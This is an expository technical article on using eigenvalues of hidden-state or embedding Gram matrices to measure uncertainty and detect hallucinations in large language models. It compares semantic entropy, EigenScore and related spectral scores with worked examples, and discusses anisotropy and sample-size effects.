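# Eigenvalues of hidden representations as a measure of uncertainty in large language models

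## Hidden states, sampled answers and the eigenvalues of a matrix

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they produce fluent text that is false or that the available evidence does not support. Hallucinations are hard to spot from the text alone, because a sentence with an invented birth year reads just like one with the correct year. Many researchers therefore look for a quantity that rises when a model is likely to be wrong, and some of these quantities come from linear algebra. A model that lacks the information to answer a question tends to give different answers when asked repeatedly, and the vectors it computes along the way point in different directions. These vectors can form the columns of a matrix. The matrix has singular values, and related matrices have eigenvalues; either set is called a spectrum. One large value and many small ones mean that the vectors nearly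 coincide, while a flat spectrum means that they spread out.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied this idea in *INSIDE* to ten sampled answers per question from LLaMA and OPT models. In *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did much the same using the effective rank, another summary of the spectrum that behaves like a count of distinct answers. They also make the bolder claim that the method gives interpretable insight into the model's internal reasoning. Whether it does depends a good deal on which vectors go into the matrix.

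### From a prompt to hidden states

A language model first cuts its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. The vector has $d$ coordinates, with $d$ usually in the thousands, and it passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two contributions to it, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) sets out:

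$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is a hidden state, the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^l$ comes from attention, which mixes in information from the vectors of other tokens, and $f_i^l$ comes from a feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Each token has one hidden state per layer, so a model with 32 layers computes 640 hidden states for a 20-token prompt.

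In a model that generates text, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Only the last token's hidden state can therefore draw on the whole text, so many methods use it to represent a complete answer. The model also uses this state to predict the next token. At the final layer, it multiplies the state by a matrix to get one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

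Because the final layer directly serves next-token prediction, its vectors may not be the best representation of meaning. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested vectors from every layer of several models on 32 text-embedding tasks, such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the final one, with average gains of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both took their vectors from the middle layer.

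### Why one question gets several answers

Up to this point nothing is random. The weights do not change between runs, so the same prompt gives the same hidden states and the same probabilities (small rounding differences aside). Chance enters when the software picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and lets the model compute the hidden states for the new token before the next draw. Wang and colleagues write this loop as

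$$y_t \sim p(y_t \mid h_{t-1};\theta), \qquad h_t = f(h_{t-1}, y_t;\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_t$ for the token at step $t$. This is a simplification, since a transformer consults the hidden states of all earlier tokens, but it puts the randomness in the right place: $f$ is deterministic, and only the draw of $y_t$ involves chance. (Their introduction instead speaks of stochasticity during forward propagation, which does not fit these equations.) Two runs on the same question agree exactly until they draw different tokens. From there on their hidden states differ, because each run feeds a different text back into the same network.

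How soon the runs diverge depends on the sampling settings. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and a high one spreads it more evenly. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Chen and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5 and drew only from the five most probable tokens, while Wang and colleagues used temperature 1.0. The spread among ten answers therefore reflects the settings as well as the model, and raw values from different set-ups are not directly comparable.

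Repeated sampling exposes only some hallucinations. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the term confabulations for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. But a model that has learned a common misconception from its training data repeats the same error in all ten samples. Its ten vectors lie close together, so no measure of spread will detect the error.

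Answers can also vary for reasons other than ignorance. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or randomness in the question, the data or the sampling. If someone asks when the war ended without saying which war, the answers may vary no matter how much information the model has. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as the birth year of an obscure official, and more information would reduce it. A set of ten varied answers can look the same in both cases. In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do not try to separate the two, reasoning that both contribute to errors. Wang and colleagues consider epistemic uncertainty the critical kind for detecting hallucinations.

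### Wording, meaning and semantic entropy

The simplest measure of uncertainty uses the probabilities that the model already computes. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and the entropy of the distribution over answers is high when many answers are about equally likely. But the same fact can be phrased in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that is uncertain whether to generate "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital". The token probabilities reflect this uncertainty from the first token on, but it is only about the wording.

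Their remedy is semantic entropy. It takes several sampled answers, groups those that share a meaning, adds up the probabilities within each group $c$, and computes the entropy over groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c\mid x)\,\log p(c\mid x), \qquad p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c} p(s\mid x)$$

Suppose a model answers the question about France's capital with "Paris", "Rome" and "London", with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.94, and grouping the answers by meaning doesn't change it because all three differ. Now suppose the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome". The ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but the first two answers merge into one group with probability 0.9, and the semantic entropy falls to 0.33. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, a variant called discrete semantic entropy uses the share of sampled answers in each group instead.

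The result then depends on how the answers are grouped. Kuhn and colleagues use an entailment model, a smaller network that takes two passages and labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Two answers share a meaning if each entails the other, given the question. The question is included because a short answer such as "Paris" entails little on its own. When they labelled 300 generations by hand, the model's labels matched theirs in 92.7% of cases on the trivia dataset TriviaQA and in 95.5% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions.

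This all-or-nothing test can separate answers that are compatible. Farquhar and colleagues report a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, where some samples gave only the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The clustering put them in different groups, and the method wrongly predicted a confabulation. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) argues more generally that a harmless change of wording or a correct extra detail can break two-way entailment. It proposes using the average cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings instead, where an embedding is a single vector that represents a whole answer. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) still computes entropy over groups of answers but forms the groups from distances between embeddings.

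It is unclear whether embeddings group answers better than other methods do. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared several methods with a human's grouping of the same answers. Agreement scores for a prompted language model, an entailment model and density-based clustering of embeddings were all between 0.60 and 0.89, and none of the three was consistently the best.

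Most of this literature compares uncertainty scores by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Across 30 combinations of task and model, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for ordinary entropy, so grouping answers by meaning helps a good deal. The models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all small or old by current standards.

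The AUROC uses the scores only to rank answers, so doubling every score or taking its logarithm leaves the AUROC unchanged. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that a score of 3 corresponds to three meanings. The AUROC also depends on how researchers decide which answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference answer, reaches about 0.5. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, object that an answer can contain several hallucinated words without much change in its ROUGE-L score.

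The score's AUROC depends on the sampling temperature. Wang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B at several temperatures, using the best of four choices of layer at each one. The average AUROC over four datasets was 0.68 at temperature 0.1, 0.78 at both 0.5 and 1.0, and 0.64 at 2.0. At very low temperatures there is little variation to measure, and at very high ones the answers can vary even when the model has the knowledge.

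### Singular values, eigenvalues and the Gram matrix

Spectral measures are computed directly from the vectors, without the grouping step. Let $A$ be a representation matrix whose columns are $n$ hidden states or embeddings. The $n \times n$ Gram matrix $G = A^\top A$ contains the inner product of every pair of columns. If the columns have length 1, each inner product is the cosine of the angle between the two columns. An eigenvector of $G$ is a nonzero vector $v$ that $G$ only scales, so that $Gv = \lambda v$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. The singular values of $A$ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $G$.

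Two unit vectors at an angle $\phi$ illustrate what the eigenvalues mean. Their Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and $\cos\phi$ elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are $1+\cos\phi$ and $1-\cos\phi$. The table lists the larger one first.

| Angle | Inner product | Eigenvalues of $G$ | Singular values of $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 2, 0 | 1.41, 0 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.22, 0.71 |
| 90° | 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

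The largest eigenvalue measures how much of the vectors' squared length a single direction can capture. At 60 degrees, the best direction runs halfway between the two vectors, 30 degrees from each. It captures $\cos^2 30° = 0.75$ of each vector's squared length, 1.5 in total, and the perpendicular direction captures the remaining 0.5. The eigenvalues always add up to the total squared length, here 2, so only the split between them changes as the vectors move apart.

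Eigenvalues of (2, 0) indicate one meaning and (1, 1) two meanings only if answers with different meanings have perpendicular vectors. Two exactly opposite vectors also give (2, 0), the same as two identical ones. The eigenvalues also depend on the vectors' lengths. Two perpendicular vectors of lengths 2 and 1 give eigenvalues of 4 and 1, which can look like partial agreement.

Many papers modify the Gram matrix before they compute its eigenvalues. Dividing it by the sum of its eigenvalues gives a density matrix, whose eigenvalues sum to one and can be treated as probabilities. For two unit vectors 60 degrees apart, they are 0.75 and 0.25. The usual covariance matrix is computed after subtracting the average embedding from each embedding. Chen and colleagues call their matrix of inner products between answers a covariance matrix, but their formula instead subtracts from each embedding the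 average of its own coordinates. Ten identical answers therefore still give one large eigenvalue, as in an ordinary Gram matrix, whereas the eigenvalues of the usual covariance matrix would all be zero.

### What the columns stand for

The same formulas apply to any set of vectors, and papers on the spectrum of a model's "representations" can mean very different matrices. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) labels each hidden state by its response, token position and layer. To build a representation matrix, researchers usually vary one of these labels and fix or average over the others.

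Chen and colleagues sample ten answers to each question and take the last token's hidden state at the middle layer from each, which gives ten columns and a ten-by-ten table of inner products. The resulting score describes the whole set of answers to a question, so it cannot show which of them is false. Wang and colleagues use the same columns in their main experiments. They also tried five layers per answer, which gives fifty columns and mixes differences between answers with differences between layers. For Llama-2-7b with ten answers, the choice of layers made little difference to the average AUROC, which was 0.764 with the middle layer, 0.760 with the middle five and 0.763 with the last.

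Other methods use one column per token of a single text, so they need no repeated sampling and can score a particular answer. Sriramanan and colleagues include the tokens of both the prompt and the response. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (Medina, Isufaj and colleagues, 2026) uses only the response, and *D-Score* (2026) uses the tokens of an input text at one fixed layer. Longer texts have more columns, so raw values can grow with length. To correct for this, Sriramanan and colleagues divide by the number of tokens, and Medina and colleagues divide by the largest entropy possible at that length.

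Spread across tokens differs from spread across answers, and its interpretation is less settled. Skean and colleagues apply the same entropy formula to the tokens within a prompt and to a set of prompts, each represented by one averaged vector. They read a high value within a prompt as a sign of diverse, less redundant features. Medina and colleagues apply a closely related formula to the tokens of a response and read a high value as a sign of uncertainty.

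The columns can also come from different layers. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues took a single response, computed the effective rank over every three consecutive layers, and averaged the results. Each column is the previous one plus whatever the next layer added, so the matrix tracks how processing changes a vector but holds no information about alternative answers.

Nikitin and colleagues do not use hidden states. They start from the observation that semantic entropy treats "apple" as being as different from "granny smith" as it is from "house". To capture degrees of similarity, they run an entailment model on every pair of answers and use its outputs as the weights of a graph with one node per answer. From the graph they derive a matrix of graded similarities, which they scale into a density matrix. Mathematically, this is the Gram matrix of some set of vectors, but no network computed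 those vectors. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works when a model's text output is all that is available.

### The model's own hidden states and separate encoders

An answer's embedding can come from the model that wrote the answer or from a separate text encoder, a network that receives only the finished text and maps sentences of similar meaning to similar vectors. Chen and colleagues compute their uncertainty score from the hidden states of the model under test. They use a separate encoder, nli-roberta-large, only to judge correctness in part of their evaluation, where an answer counts as correct if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the reference answer's embedding is above 0.9.

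When the model that wrote an answer is closed, Sriramanan and colleagues run the prompt and the finished answer through an open substitute, such as Llama 2, and analyse the substitute's hidden states instead of those of the model that wrote the answer.

A spectrum from a separate encoder or a substitute may detect errors well, but it is weak evidence about what happened inside the original model because it is computed only from the text. Chen and colleagues motivate using the model's own hidden states by arguing that semantic information is lost when the model converts its internal states into tokens. But the weights and the text so far determine the hidden states, so anyone with the weights can recover them by feeding the prompt and a finished answer back through the model. Two samples with identical wording have identical hidden states at every layer, so ten sampled answers have different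 hidden states only because their texts differ.

The model's hidden states can add information about how the model itself represents the sampled answers. Two answers that an encoder places far apart may be close together in the hidden states of the model that wrote them, or vice versa. Testing whether this information helps requires computing the same spectral score twice on the same answers, once with the encoder's vectors and once with the model's hidden states.

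## When eigenvalues count the meanings in a set of answers

Suppose ten sampled answers place an obscure official's birth in Leeds six times, in York three times and in Hull once, each time in slightly different words. A reader would sort them into three groups. If the answers' embeddings are the columns of a representation matrix, the eigenvalues of its Gram matrix give the number of groups and their sizes without any sorting, provided that:

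- answers with the same meaning have embeddings that point in the same direction;
- answers with different meanings have perpendicular embeddings;
- all embeddings have length 1; and
- the sample is large enough for the group sizes to match how often the model gives each answer.

Real embeddings meet these conditions only roughly, and different failures push the count in different directions.

### The ideal case

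If the embeddings behave as described, every inner product is either 1 (same meaning) or 0 (different meanings). With the answers listed group by group, the Gram matrix consists of blocks of ones along the diagonal:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} J_6 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & J_3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & J_1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $J_m$ is the $m \times m$ matrix of ones. The eigenvalues of a block-diagonal matrix are those of its blocks. Multiplying $J_m$ by a vector of $m$ ones gives $m$ times that vector, so $m$ is an eigenvalue. Multiplying it by any vector whose entries add up to zero gives the zero vector, and there are $m-1$ such independent vectors. Each block therefore contributes one eigenvalue equal to its size, and its other eigenvalues are zero. In the example, the eigenvalues are 6, 3 and 1, followed by seven zeros. Reordering the answers can change the matrix but not its eigenvalues.

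Dividing by ten gives a density matrix with eigenvalues 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These are the shares that discrete semantic entropy uses, so the two entropies are identical:

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

(A nat is the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms.) The exponential of 0.90 is 2.45, the effective number of meanings. Three equally common meanings would give 3, but the result is lower here because Leeds dominates.

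This algebra comes from outside hallucination research. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed the exponential of the eigenvalue entropy as a general measure of diversity. They proved that $n$ completely dissimilar items score $n$ and identical items score 1. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, proved the version for groups of unequal size. Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes*, then proved it for the sampled answers of language models, including models that also take images.

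Even with perfect embeddings, there is more than one way to turn the spectrum into a count. Pasarkar and Dieng define a family of scores with an order $q$, where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the density matrix:

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

At $q=0$, the score is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which is 3 in the example. As $q$ approaches 1, the score approaches the exponential of the entropy, 2.45. As $q$ goes to infinity, it approaches one divided by the largest eigenvalue, 1.67. A lower $q$ gives rare answers more weight. When Pasarkar and Dieng tested a collection with four classes of very unequal size, the score at $q=1$ was only about 3.

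The condition on lengths is the easiest to satisfy, because one can divide each embedding by its length. Without this step, Hull, the rarest answer, would have the largest eigenvalue, 9, if its embedding had length 3.

### How far a similarity error can move an eigenvalue

Hoche and colleagues also bound the effect of imperfect embeddings. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference between an actual inner product and its ideal value of 0 or 1. The actual Gram matrix is the ideal one plus an error matrix $\Delta$, whose entries are at most $\epsilon$ in absolute value. The diagonal of $\Delta$ is zero because every embedding has length 1.

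Weyl's inequality limits how much the eigenvalues can change: adding $\Delta$ moves none of them by more than the largest absolute eigenvalue of $\Delta$. That number is in turn no larger than the square root of the sum of all squared entries of $\Delta$. With $N$ answers there are $N(N-1)$ entries off the diagonal, so

$$|\lambda_i - \lambda_i^*| \le \sqrt{N(N-1)}\;\epsilon$$

where $\lambda_i^*$ is the ideal eigenvalue. For ten answers the right-hand side is about $9.5\,\epsilon$. An error of 0.1 in the cosines could therefore shift an eigenvalue by 0.95, which would nearly wipe out the 1 that stands for Hull. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the permitted shift is 4.7, and since the ten eigenvalues add up to ten, the bound no longer rules out much.

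A bound of this kind describes the worst case, and errors of mixed sign partly cancel, but something close to the worst case can easily arise. Suppose ten answers all have different meanings, but every pair has cosine $\epsilon$ instead of 0. The largest eigenvalue then rises from 1 to $1+9\epsilon$, which is close to the bound. A modest similarity shared by all pairs can therefore distort the largest eigenvalue more than larger errors in a few pairs.

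### Paraphrases with different embeddings

Two sentences with the same meaning rarely have the same embedding, so the cosine similarity between them is usually below 1. Hoche and colleagues reproduce three pairs of near-equivalent sentences, for which a sentence encoder gave cosines of 0.974, 0.927 and 0.893. One pair consists of "The mitochondria produce energy for the cells" and a rewording of it. An entailment model failed to recognise any of the three pairs as equivalent, so the cosines are the better guide on these examples.

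Cosines slightly below 1 between answers with the same meaning can noticeably inflate the count. If $n$ answers share one meaning and every pair has cosine $a$, the Gram matrix has one eigenvalue of $1+(n-1)a$ and $n-1$ eigenvalues of $1-a$. With ten answers and $a=0.9$, that is one eigenvalue of 9.1 and nine of 0.1. The exponential of the entropy of the normalized eigenvalues is then 1.65, although there is only one meaning. Each small eigenvalue adds little to the entropy, but together the nine contribute 0.41 of the 0.50 nats.

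More samples increase this error because they add small eigenvalues. A hundred paraphrases with the same cosine have a count of 2.18. Raising the order $q$ reduces the error. For ten paraphrases, the score is 1.10 at infinite order and 10 at order zero, since ten different texts will almost always have ten nonzero eigenvalues. The low orders that detect rare meanings are also the most affected by differences in wording, so every choice of $q$ involves a trade-off.

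### Rival answers with similar embeddings

The opposite error occurs when answers that disagree have similar embeddings. If a model gives two conflicting answers equally often, each in fixed wording, and their embeddings have cosine similarity $c$, the eigenvalues of the density matrix are $(1+c)/2$ and $(1-c)/2$.

| Cosine between the rivals | Eigenvalue shares | Exponential of the entropy |
|---|---|---|
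| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.90, 0.10 | 1.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.95, 0.05 | 1.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.995, 0.005 | 1.03 |

The count falls slowly at first as the cosine between two different answers rises, so a moderate cosine causes little error. At a cosine of 0.9, the count is 1.22 instead of 2, which is lower than the 1.65 for ten paraphrases of a single answer at the same cosine. A model that is split between two answers can therefore appear more certain than one that gives the same answer in ten wordings.

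*Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models* (Gruber, Walha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from TriviaQA. Phi-4 Mini was asked what links Bollywood, Hollywood and Lollywood, and produced 20 answers. Eight were correct (the film-making industry) and twelve were wrong (film-making in the Indian subcontinent). The largest eigenvalue of the density matrix was 0.81. If the answers within each group had identical embeddings, it would be 0.60 with the two groups perpendicular, and a cosine of about 0.6 between the groups would be enough to explain the difference.

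Kernel Language Entropy, the method of Nikitin and colleagues, deliberately uses degrees of similarity, on the view that related answers should not have perpendicular embeddings. This is a reasonable way to measure disagreement, but the eigenvalues then no longer count meanings. Two answers can also be similar for different reasons. "Granny smith" and "apple" can describe the same object, but the official cannot have been born in both Leeds and York, however much the two cities have in common.

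The hardest cases are probably contradictory answers that share most of their words. In the example from Farquhar and colleagues, the right and wrong targets of sotorasib, KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D, differ by one letter. A very crude encoder, which gives each word its own perpendicular vector and adds up the vectors in a sentence, shows why this could be a problem. Two ten-word sentences that differ in one word have a cosine of 0.9, even if only that word answers the question. If each answer is just that one word, the cosine is 0. So instructions about answer length could change the spectrum without changing the model's uncertainty.

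Trained encoders do much better than this. Hoche and colleagues reproduce three pairs of sentences, one of which describes what happens to heated ice. The sentences in that pair share only the words "ice" and "water", so the crude encoder would give a cosine of 0.22, while the trained one gives 0.893. The trained encoder can therefore detect agreement between different wordings. Because all three pairs are paraphrases, they don't show whether it can also detect disagreement between similar wordings.

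### Testing the count on groups of known size

Hoche and colleagues also ran a small test of how closely real eigenvalues match the ideal ones. For each of 100 questions about images, they had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write ten paraphrases of the reference answer and five paraphrases of an answer with a different meaning. The ideal eigenvalues are therefore 10, 5 and thirteen zeros. They computed the actual eigenvalues from a small sentence encoder (all-MiniLM-L6-v2) and from the model's own hidden states. For the hidden states, they picked the layer whose Gram matrix was closest to the ideal one.

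| Embedding | Largest eigenvalue | Second largest | Sum of the other thirteen | Largest cosine error $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 10.00 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence encoder | 8.41 | 3.96 | 2.63 | 0.49 |
| Hidden states | 11.73 | 1.85 | 1.42 | 0.67 |

The fourth column follows from the others because the fifteen eigenvalues add up to 15. The encoder keeps the two groups in nearly the right proportion, but differences between paraphrases account for some of the total. The hidden states largely merge the groups. If all pairs within a group had one cosine and all pairs across groups had another, the averages would correspond to roughly 0.80 within groups and 0.14 across groups for the encoder, and 0.89 and 0.62 for the hidden states.

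Hoche and colleagues conclude that the encoder captures the groups better. This is clearly right for the two largest eigenvalues, but the hidden states come closer to the ideal value for the exponential of the entropy. Ideal groups of ten and five give 1.89. Applied to the averaged spectra, the formula gives between 2.0 and 2.5 for the hidden states and between 2.7 and 4.2 for the encoder, depending on how the remaining 2.63 is divided among the encoder's thirteen small eigenvalues. The hidden states come closer because similarity between rival answers lowers the count, which partly cancels the increase caused by dissimilar paraphrases. That balance could easily change from one model or question to the next, so this result is not a reason to trust the hidden states more.

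The test is small, and the rival answers were written in response to a prompt that asked only for a different meaning. They may therefore have resembled the reference less closely than the wrong answers a model gives when it is unsure. Still, the errors are large enough that Hoche and colleagues train a classifier on the whole spectrum instead of applying a fixed formula to the eigenvalues. The classifier learns which patterns go with errors from examples labelled as correct or incorrect.

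### Directions that all hidden states share

Anisotropy, the tendency of a model's hidden states to cluster around a common direction, may partly explain why hidden states merge groups that a small encoder separates. When hidden states cluster this way, two of them have a high cosine similarity even if their texts are unrelated.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured this in 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they took the layer where languages shared representations most and averaged the cosine over 5,000 random pairs of hidden states. The averages ranged from 0.86 to 0.99, with Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B and OPT-6.7B all at 0.99. If ten answers with ten different meanings had pairwise cosines of 0.99, the exponential of the entropy would be 1.07.

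The severity of the problem varies with the model and the kind of hidden state. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last tokens of different prompts, which is closer to how Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues represent an answer. The average cosine was about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model but about 0.8 for a Pythia model, and it changed little from layer to layer. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), however, reports that the cosines for individual word vectors in Llama models jump at the second layer and then fall. A measurement for one kind of hidden state is therefore a poor guide to another, even within one family of models.

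None of these figures come from ten answers to the same question. Such answers probably have higher cosines than unrelated prompts, because the last token of each can attend to the same question and instructions. When *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares versions of a question, it averages only over the question's own tokens, leaving out the system instruction and chat template so that identical text does not affect the cosines. One could similarly average over only the tokens of each sampled answer, but the question would still influence the cosines because those tokens attend to it.

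Averaging also carries a risk because some hidden states contain massive activations, a few coordinates that are far larger than the rest. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) cites values a thousand to a million times larger than typical, mostly at special tokens such as the one that marks the beginning of a text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces their onset to one layer, where the first token's hidden state suddenly grows and becomes nearly the same for every input.

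If the first token's vector has length 1,000 and ten other tokens have vectors of length 1, the average over all eleven is within about 0.01 radians of the first token's direction. If that direction is the same for every answer, the averages for any two answers have a cosine of at least 0.9998, regardless of what the answers mean. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this problem. Using only the last token usually does too, but massive activations can also occur at delimiters, and an answer's last token may be a delimiter.

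*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* finds that the first token's large hidden state is the main reason the spectrum's entropy drops in the middle layers. The columns of its matrix are the tokens of one text, so the drop is not evidence that different answers become more alike in those layers, which Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use.

### What centring and normalising change

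Dividing each embedding by its length leaves the angles unchanged, so it does not reduce anisotropy. The obvious remedy is to subtract the component that the embeddings share, but the result depends on which average is used to estimate it.

Subtracting the ten answers' own average makes the count wrong, because it removes one dimension. Three perfectly separated groups then leave only two nonzero eigenvalues. For groups of 6, 3 and 1, these are 4.07 and 1.33, which are no longer group sizes. Scaling the eigenvalues to sum to one makes the problem worse. Two perpendicular meanings with five answers each then have a count of 1, while ten paraphrases of one answer with pairwise cosine 0.9 have nine equal eigenvalues and a count of 9, so a model that always agrees with itself looks far less certain than one that is evenly split. A score that keeps the absolute size of the eigenvalues would avoid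 this reversal, since they add up to 5 for the two meanings and only 0.9 for the paraphrases.

A safer choice is an average over many unrelated texts. Suppose 90% of every embedding's squared length lies along one common direction, and the remaining parts of two rival answers are perpendicular, so the answers have a cosine of 0.9. Subtracting the common part and rescaling to length 1 reduces the cosine to 0 and raises the count from 1.22 to the correct value of 2. But this also magnifies differences in wording, lowering the cosine of two paraphrases from 0.97 to 0.70. Subtracting the average leaves in place whatever the answers share from responding to the same question.

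The centring step in EigenScore, the score of Chen and colleagues, subtracts the average of an embedding's own coordinates from each coordinate. This removes only the component along the vector whose entries are all equal, so the anisotropy remains unless the direction the embeddings share is that vector.

Subtracting an average is also not enough for every model. Holmström and colleagues counted how many directions are needed to capture 98% of the variance around the mean. For OPT-6.7B the number was 3,477, so most of its high cosine similarity comes from a shared offset that subtraction would remove. For Qwen3-8B, SmolLM3-3B and BLOOM-7.1B it was 2, so two directions would still dominate the spectrum after centring.

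Such a spectrum can miss important information. Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the language of a text from a model's hidden states. At the layers where two directions dominated, a classifier restricted to those directions did no better than chance, while one that used all the other directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. The difference between two answers, such as Leeds and York, may not be stored in the same place as language, but the result shows that a model can store a clear distinction in directions that have almost no effect on the largest eigenvalues.

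Methods that depend only on which vectors are closest seem less vulnerable. One measure in the same study uses each token's five nearest neighbours, and subtracting the mean changed it by only 0.003 on average. This is a reason to group embeddings by proximity before computing an entropy, although doing so brings back the step that spectral measures were meant to avoid.

### What a small sample misses

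The remaining condition is that the sample be large enough. Ten answers give a Gram matrix with ten eigenvalues, so no count based on them can exceed ten. If a model had 30 equally likely answers, a sample of ten would contain 8.6 different ones on average, and the count would miss the rest even with perfect embeddings.

The more common problem is that the sample misses rare meanings. If the model in the running example gives Hull with probability 0.1, the chance that Hull is missing from ten answers is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* calculates how many meanings a sample misses on average when the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. Ten answers miss an average of 0.5 meanings if there are four in total, and one if there are five. Discrete semantic entropy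 therefore tends to be too low, as does the entropy of the eigenvalues in the ideal case, where the two are equal.

Ecologists have the same difficulty when they estimate how many species live in an area from a limited number of sightings. The Good–Turing method, which that paper borrows, looks at the meanings that occur exactly once. If there are $f_1$ of them among $n$ answers, it estimates the chance that the next answer has a new meaning as $f_1/n$. Dividing the observed number of meanings $k$ by the remaining probability gives

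$$\widehat{S} = \frac{k}{1 - f_1/n}$$

For the groups of 6, 3 and 1, this is $3/0.9 = 3.33$. If all ten answers differ, the formula divides by zero, so the paper uses a spectral estimate instead. Otherwise, it uses the larger of the two estimates.

The spectral estimate uses a graph with one node per answer and edge weights from an entailment model, rather than a Gram matrix of embeddings. The weights determine the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix whose eigenvalues show how the graph splits into separate parts. In the ideal case, it has one zero eigenvalue for each meaning, however many answers share that meaning. Summing $\max(0, 1-\lambda_i)$ over the eigenvalues then gives exactly 3 for Leeds, York and Hull. Unlike the Gram matrix, this sum does not reflect how many of the answers are Leeds.

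*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compares entropy estimates from ten answers with semantic entropy computed from a hundred. Correcting the estimates for unseen meanings lowered their mean squared error for all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The error fell most on questions with many acceptable answers. On the biomedical dataset BioASQ, where a question can have up to 15 reference answers, it fell from 1.6–2.0 to 0.7–0.8.

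In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimate the number of meanings itself. Their method, SHADE, combines a refined Good–Turing estimate with a softer spectral count, the sum of $e^{-\beta\lambda_i}$ over the Laplacian's eigenvalues, where $\beta$ is a constant. SHADE takes a weighted average of the two if the sample seems to cover most of the probability, and something close to the larger one if not. They sampled a hundred answers per question from four models, treated the number of meanings in the full set as the true number, and estimated it from smaller subsets. The table shows the mean absolute error.

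| Answers used | Meanings observed | Good–Turing | Laplacian count | SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 3.66 | 3.98 | 2.86 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.01 |
| 25 | 2.66 | 2.50 | 2.88 | 2.05 |
| 50 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 2.47 | 1.14 |

At ten answers, the usual sample size in this literature, even the best method is off by three meanings on average. The true errors may well be larger, since even a hundred answers can miss rare meanings. The Laplacian count is slightly better than simple counting at five and ten answers but clearly worse at 50, probably because more samples reveal more meanings but don't correct errors in the similarities between answers.

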